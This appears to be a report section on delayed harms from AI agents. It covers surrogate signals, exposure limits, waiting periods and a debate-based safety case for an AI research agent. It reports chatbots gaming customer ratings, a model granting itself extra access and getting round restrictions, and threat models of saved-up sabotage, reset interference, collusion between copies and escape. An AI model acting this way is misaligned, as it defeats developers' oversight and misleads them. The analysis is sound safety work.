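One workshop participant gave a similar example. A platform might find that people who are active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60, and then send everybody a notification every seven days. This raises activity on day 7 without giving anybody a better reason to stay. The shopping chatbots that learned to raise customers' immediate ratings had broken the link between the early signal and the late outcome in the same way.

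Even Esposito and colleagues' formula for a changing link does not cover this case. It assumes that the losses, however unfavourable, do not depend on the learner's actions, but here the agent's behaviour changes what a customer's silence indicates. Their algorithm would also adjust slowly, because it averages over all its records. If it had recorded 9,000 quiet customers of whom 20% never returned, and then 1,000 of whom 35% never returned, its estimate would be 21.5%.

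An early signal can stay linked to the late outcome even when a system is optimised against it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) trained rules for targeting customers on a surrogate index and later compared them with revenue over 18 months. Rules trained on the first months' revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Rules trained on the index performed similarly to rules trained on the real 18-month revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues point out that this comparison had little statistical power. Spotify's system also ranks podcasts by a forecast, but it can only reorder existing shows and cannot write to listeners or change what counts as a day of listening. A language-model agent that talks to customers has many more ways to move a signal without improving the outcome.

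Using several signals makes this harder. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a clickbait advertisement gets many clicks but few purchases, and adding time spent on the seller's website reduces the error from relying on clicks alone. The refund agent might still learn to produce every signal in the index. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) proposes checking that a signal stays aligned with the real effect across a range of changed conditions. But somebody has to specify that range in advance, and training may produce a change outside it.

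### Checking the signal against late outcomes

The workshop participants agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long-run experiments, and that even a few are valuable. The random tenth of late outcomes that the shop keeps out of training can serve this purpose, as long as the shop doesn't use them to build the index either. When those outcomes arrive, the shop can compare them with the index's predictions.

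The shop should make this comparison separately for each version of the agent, since any update may break the link between the index and the outcome. Suppose the index predicts that 5% of requests will end in a bank dispute, but the true figure under the new version is 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the shop needs about 480 held-out outcomes. At ten a day, the decisions take 48 days and the last dispute notices take another 90 to arrive, for a total of about four and a half months. If the company replaces its model every 73 days, the result arrives when the next version is also about to be replaced. Holding out every request would shorten the check only to 95 days, because the 90-day wait doesn't depend on sample size.

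The overall average can also hide a change in how well the early signal predicts the late outcome, for example if the new version happens to receive easier requests. To check for this, the shop can let the previous version handle a random share of requests and compare the two versions on cases with the same early signal. In the ten-day review example, 80% of quiet customers return under the old version and 65% under the new one. This difference shows that the signal no longer captures the agent's whole effect. Athey and colleagues tested surrogacy in Riverside with the same kind of comparison. The shop should repeat it separately for regulars and one-time buyers, because a gain in one group can hide a loss in the other.

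A signal that passes for one kind of decision may fail for another. Workshop participants generally found that an index works only for experiments of the same type and can go out of date as those experiments change. If the refund agent starts to negotiate partial refunds, the shop needs to collect new late outcomes for that task before it can rely on the old signal.

The shop should decide beforehand how large a gap it will accept. If the gap is larger, it should stop training on the signal, return to the last version for which signal and outcome agreed, and use the slower outcome until it understands what went wrong. Adding the new outcomes to the index and continuing to train is reasonable if somebody has found the cause and can remove it, for instance by counting complaints for 30 days instead of seven. If nobody has, the agent may learn to exploit the next weakness, which is Christiano's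 worry about training on failures found late.

Even a good check detects the problem only after some harm has happened. If, for 95 days, 3% more requests than predicted end in disputes, the shop loses about 285 payments of $40, or $11,400, which it can absorb. The heart trial had a placebo group and the researchers counted every death, but about 37 more patients still died on the drugs than would be expected at the placebo death rate.

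## Limiting what can build up, and judging a complete safety argument

When evidence about an agent's decisions can't arrive sooner, the agent's owner can still limit the harm done in the meantime by giving the agent fewer decisions, restricting what each one can do, favouring reversible actions, or keeping the agent out of use for a while. A complete safety argument then has to show that these limits hold until late harms have had time to appear.

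### Exposure before a correction

The loss to expect while a fault goes uncorrected, or *exposure*, is

decisions per day × harm per bad decision × error rate × days until correction.

If the refund agent decides 100 requests a day, 2% of its decisions are bad, each bad decision costs $100, and the shop needs 91 days to learn of a fault and retrain, the exposure is $18,200. A shop with $20,000 in the bank would barely survive. Halving any of the four factors halves the exposure, so a shop that can't shorten the delay can still reduce its exposure by giving the agent fewer or smaller requests to decide.

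The shop knows least about the error rate. It may have measured 2% over ordinary weeks, but those measurements would have missed a fault that stays hidden for three months. If fraudsters find a trick that always works and use it in one request out of five, the error rate is at least 20% and the exposure is at least $182,000. If every decision were bad, the exposure would be $910,000. This is Christiano's ρk for a shop that waits for the bank, and calculating it requires no assumption about the error rate.

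A shop can cap the number of outstanding decisions, meaning those whose results the bank could still overturn, without measuring the agent's error rate. If the shop can afford to lose $20,000 and each bad decision costs $100, it can let the agent have 200 decisions outstanding at any time. Over 90 days, that is only about two a day. If the shop has good reason to think that no hidden trick could affect more than a fifth of requests, it can allow about 11 a day. The delay limits how much work the agent can do. If the bank's notices took nine days instead of 90, the same $20,000 would cover ten times as many decisions a day.

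A cap on the size of each action needs a cap on the total as well, because a customer can split one large fraudulent claim into 50 small ones. The cap on the total has to cover all copies of the agent together. If 1,000 copies each have their own $20,000 limit, the shop's combined limit is $20 million.

A staged release raises the number of decisions in steps. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (sealed test environments) during research, then lets staff use them under close monitoring, and releases them to the public last. To protect against late harms, each step has to last longer than the outcome delay. If the shop starts the agent on 1% of requests and doubles the share every week, the agent handles all of them by the eighth week, before a notice that takes 60 days can arrive. By day 90 the agent has made about 5,000 decisions, compared with 90 if it had stayed at 1%. If the shop instead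 raised the share tenfold at each step, and waited for the notices from one step before starting the next, the full rollout would take at least six months.

A bad decision does less harm if the agent chooses actions that somebody can undo. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes the model's safety tests, includes an evaluation on more than 100 coding tasks. One score measures whether the model avoids destructive or irreversible operations, such as deleting whole folders, unless it takes suitable care. When instructed not to run such operations without approval, the model almost always avoided them.

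Instructions helped less reliably against a related habit. During training, the model sometimes gave itself more access when something blocked it. An automated review flagged such behaviour in about 0.2% of training episodes. It is safer if the system keeps a copy of whatever the agent deletes, so that the agent cannot make a permanent change. The company has to keep the copy for longer than it takes to find a fault. If it erases backups after 30 days, it cannot use them to reverse a deletion it discovers on day 60.

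### Waiting periods

A company can also delay using a model it has finished training. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines legislation that would impose such a limit on all frontier companies. According to the passages that Häggström (2026) quotes in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.

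Both waits are meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. Most of the public argument has been about how much time the waits gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait, if companies kept it up throughout, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model from Lifland's forecasting group and explain that the gain is small because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly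 worse. Häggström calls the 14 days grossly inadequate and wants the company to stop.

Someone judging a deployment asks instead what a wait would reveal about the model. The table shows, for three detection times from published incidents, how many days people would still use a faulty model before anyone found the fault. The calculation assumes that testing during the wait finds a fault as quickly as ordinary use would.

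| Time needed to find the fault | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days, as with the GPT-4o update | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 72 days, as with the false police tip | 72 | 58 | 12 | 0 |
| About 210 days, as with the unauthorised access in January | 210 | 196 | 150 | 120 |

A 14-day wait would remove all exposure to the first kind of fault, about a fifth of exposure to the second, and 7% of exposure to the third. Anthropic's promise also covers only capabilities research, so it doesn't rule out other uses of the new model during the 14 days.

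An earlier and much shorter wait at the same company shows that the table's assumption is generous. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent in internal tools. A small group ran about a dozen assessments, including a replay of a week of real requests from the company's own coding agents. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviours Anthropic saw in the model emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

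Anthropic gives several reasons. The automated tester had difficulty faking very long tasks convincingly, and many of the worst behaviours are rare, so finding them takes a lot of transcripts. A small test group also could not reproduce the variety of work the model later met, and the short window led people to concentrate on blatant failures. A longer wait would help with the last problem, but the others come from restricting use, which a longer wait would prolong. Monitoring of internal use later found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a test with 5,000 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no such attempt.

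Anthropic still considers the 24-hour test worthwhile and plans to repeat it with more realistic tasks. A delay helps more when people use the time well. Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times reports that Amodei credits this delay with letting staff move to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems. Those problems already existed and could be found by looking, whereas a harm that takes two years of use to develop would not have been among them.

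### A safety case for an AI research agent

Whether such limits are enough depends on the rest of the deployment, so a developer needs an argument that covers all of it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI treats safety cases for AI as a goal to work towards, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

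Buhl and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to show that a highly capable AI agent works in a low-stakes setting. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They call their argument a sketch because some of the evidence it relies on does not exist yet.

The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and then sends out a paper. The developers retrain the agent every k steps, using rewards from *debate*, in which two AI models argue over each action before a simulated human judge. Debate is meant to make lying a losing strategy, because the opponent gains by pointing out flaws that the judge would have missed alone.

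A separately trained checking model debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. They also reset the data centre after each run so that nothing carries over to the next. The questions cover only conceptual and empirical matters in AI research. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that call for value judgements because they expect people to be more biased about those.

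A second copy of the system talks to the researchers and helps them plan but cannot run code. Buhl and colleagues leave its safety to a separate argument, which would have to address bad advice, manipulation and the possibility that researchers lose skill by relying on it too much. Skill loss is a slow harm, like the one that may have affected the doctors in the colonoscopy study, and the argument about the agent includes no way to detect it.

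The case for the agent rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, a point at which neither could do better by changing its policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below ε, a slightly higher figure.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

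The third claim relies on fast feedback, and a developer could check most of it from training schedules. The first claim is harder to support because a model might avoid a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out.

Late consequences cause the most trouble for the second claim. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary procedure that would follow every possible argument and counterargument to its end and ask a simulated human to settle each one. They assume this procedure would nearly always reach the truth, and they want debate to reach the same answers with a practical amount of effort. But even this procedure is limited to the arguments and evidence available at the time. If a training method causes a fault that appears after six months of use,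 a 12-hour experiment won't show it, and an exhaustive debate can only produce arguments about whether it might happen.

Buhl and colleagues mention the related problem that some true statements may be hard to defend step by step because people know them only from experience with many examples. They consider this especially likely in AI research. An experienced engineer's sense that a design will cause trouble in two years is one example. In a debate, the judge could reject the engineer's view in favor of a weaker case whose reasons are easier to lay out.

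The experimental evidence for debate is also limited. In several studies, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had read something the judge had not. As of 2025, researchers had not found the same benefit when the debaters and the judge had similar information, and the debaters may know as little about the future as the judge does.

### The bound and the count of bad actions

For losses that can vary in size, Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound on the total of

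O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

Per decision, the first part of the bound, from learning, shrinks as the system keeps running, but the second part, from wrong scores, does not. With nightly scores that lead to the wrong choice in 2% of cases, the refund shop's loss per decision after a year is at most $5.23 from learning, using the tighter delay bound ρ√(kT), and $2 from wrong scores. After about seven years, each part is $2, and from then on most of the bound comes from wrong scores.

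The main argument for the research agent is about whether the agent can take enough bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues consider three such outcomes: a false paper that misleads the developers, harmful code hidden in the output, and the agent's escape from the data centre. They work out the argument only for the first. Since they can't tell where the judge will fail, they assume the agent uses every remaining error as harmfully as it can.

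They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a run contains 2,000 actions, ε is 0.1%, and sabotage takes Z = 10 bad actions. The agent then makes two errors per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about 5 in 100,000. Over 250 runs, roughly one per working day for a year, the chance that at least one run reaches ten is about 1.2%.

This low figure depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

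| Assumption | Runs with enough errors, per 100,000 | Chance of at least one such run in 250 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1%, Z = 10, independent errors | 5 | 1.2% |
| ε = 0.3% instead | 8,400 | Over 99% |
| Z = 5 instead | 5,300 | Over 99% |
| ε = 0.1%, but all errors fall in one run out of every hundred | 1,000 | 92% |

The last row matters most for a system that might be scheming. In 99 runs out of 100 the agent makes no mistakes, and in the other it makes 200, so its average error rate is still 0.1%. This could happen unintentionally if one research question in a hundred falls into an area where the debate judge is unreliable. An agent that wanted to sabotage a particular project would also have reason to save its errors for that project. A developer using this argument therefore has to limit the error rate within each run, which takes more evidence than limiting the average over a year.

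Retraining during the run does not solve this by itself. If k is 500 actions, the agent can take ten bad actions in a row before the first update, even if all ten get bad scores in the debates. The data centre's isolation helps because the developers can discard the paper when they see the scores. Only the final check on the paper is left to catch errors that the debates miss.

If each debate catches a false paper 70% of the time and their failures are independent, five debates let through only about one false paper in 400. But the same checking model and simulated judge take part in all five, so if both miss a mistake in the first debate, they will probably miss it in the others. Buhl and colleagues also accept that asking whether a paper contains untrue claims may not catch one that is true but subtly misleading. They expect the debates over individual actions to reduce this risk somewhat.

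All these figures assume that each run is isolated from the others. If errors can add up across runs, 250 runs produce 500 errors, and the agent reaches ten after five runs on average, or one working week.

### Weaknesses and replies

Buhl and colleagues list many ways their argument could fail. The table gives the ones most relevant to harm that builds up or appears late, with their replies.

| Weakness | Reply |
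|---|---|
| Continued training makes the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions | No specific reply, though the case assumes a system that is not extremely superhuman |
| The agent sabotages research slowly, with statements that mislead without being false | Reset the data centre after each run, and perhaps look for suspicious correlations between papers |
| Staff stop following the procedure | Commit to regular checks by outsiders |
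| The agent interferes with the reset | No further safeguard |
| Separate runs act in concert without communicating, because they use the same model | No further safeguard |
| Judges make systematic errors | Choose better judges and tools, and block kinds of claim on which people tend to be wrong |

Copies could act in concert without communicating if they shared a habit, such as always picking the highest of several defensible alarm thresholds. They need no messages from each other, so neither the reset nor the offline data centre would help prevent this.

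The first weakness gets worse with time. The Z = 5 row in the table could describe the same agent a few months later, after it has learned more efficient methods through continued training. A developer would have to estimate Z again for each new version, just as they would have to re-estimate the validity of an early signal.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques and that developers need much better ones before they can rely on it, but they are hopeful about improving it. One of their ideas for high-stakes settings is to have the model propose many candidate actions and score them before it carries any out. This would remove the wait between an action and its score, but the scores would still be predictions of what happens later.

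### What the reset leaves behind

The reset clears the computers in the data centre. It has no effect on what people believe after reading the paper.

Suppose the agent writes a paper claiming that a cheap safety test finds the same faults as an expensive one. The claim is wrong, but neither the debates nor the checks detect the error. The developers reset the data centre that evening and switch to the cheap test the following week. Six months later, an incident reveals a fault that the expensive test would have caught. By then they have released two models without running the expensive test. Retraining the agent on this discovery may prevent another such paper, but somebody still has to find the decisions that relied on this one and reverse them where possible.

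All these consequences count toward the stake ρ of whichever action produced the false conclusion. An agent that cannot act outside an offline data centre can still have a high stake per decision, depending on what its readers do with its papers. The setting is low-stakes only if the readers' decisions are low-stakes, and Buhl and colleagues say little about those decisions when they describe the data centre.

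People also carry information past the reset. They read Monday's paper and send the data centre a different question on Tuesday. If Monday's paper was slightly misleading, Tuesday's run starts from a slightly wrong premise, even though the agent remembers nothing. Small errors can add up over many runs, which makes possible again the 500 errors that isolation was supposed to rule out. Ten errors take about a week to accumulate, and people may take months to discover that something is wrong.

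The exposure rule also applies to papers. If the agent writes one each working day, 1% are wrong, and finding a mistake takes six months, or 125 working days, then the developers believe 1.25 wrong papers on average at any time. If they base four decisions on each paper, five of their current decisions are based on wrong papers. That may be acceptable when each decision is about which experiment to run next. It is much less acceptable when one of the decisions is whether a new model is safe to release. For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues doubt that mistakes in alignment research can be left for later events to correct.

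The developers could have people repeat the work before relying on it, but each run replaces one to two weeks of human labour. Repeating all 250 runs a year would take five to ten full-time people and use up most of the labour the agent saves. Repeating a random tenth would take one person at most. But if 1% of runs contain a mistake, a sample of 25 has a 78% chance of containing none, so finding no mistakes would be weak evidence about the other 225.

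It makes more sense to choose which papers to check by what depends on them. The developers can record which decisions rely on each paper and treat its conclusions as provisional. They can act on a provisional conclusion if they could still reverse the decision after a year, and otherwise have people repeat the work first. If ten papers a year need to be repeated, that takes 10 to 20 weeks of work. The record also makes late corrections easier, because the developers already know which decisions to reopen when a paper turns out to be wrong.
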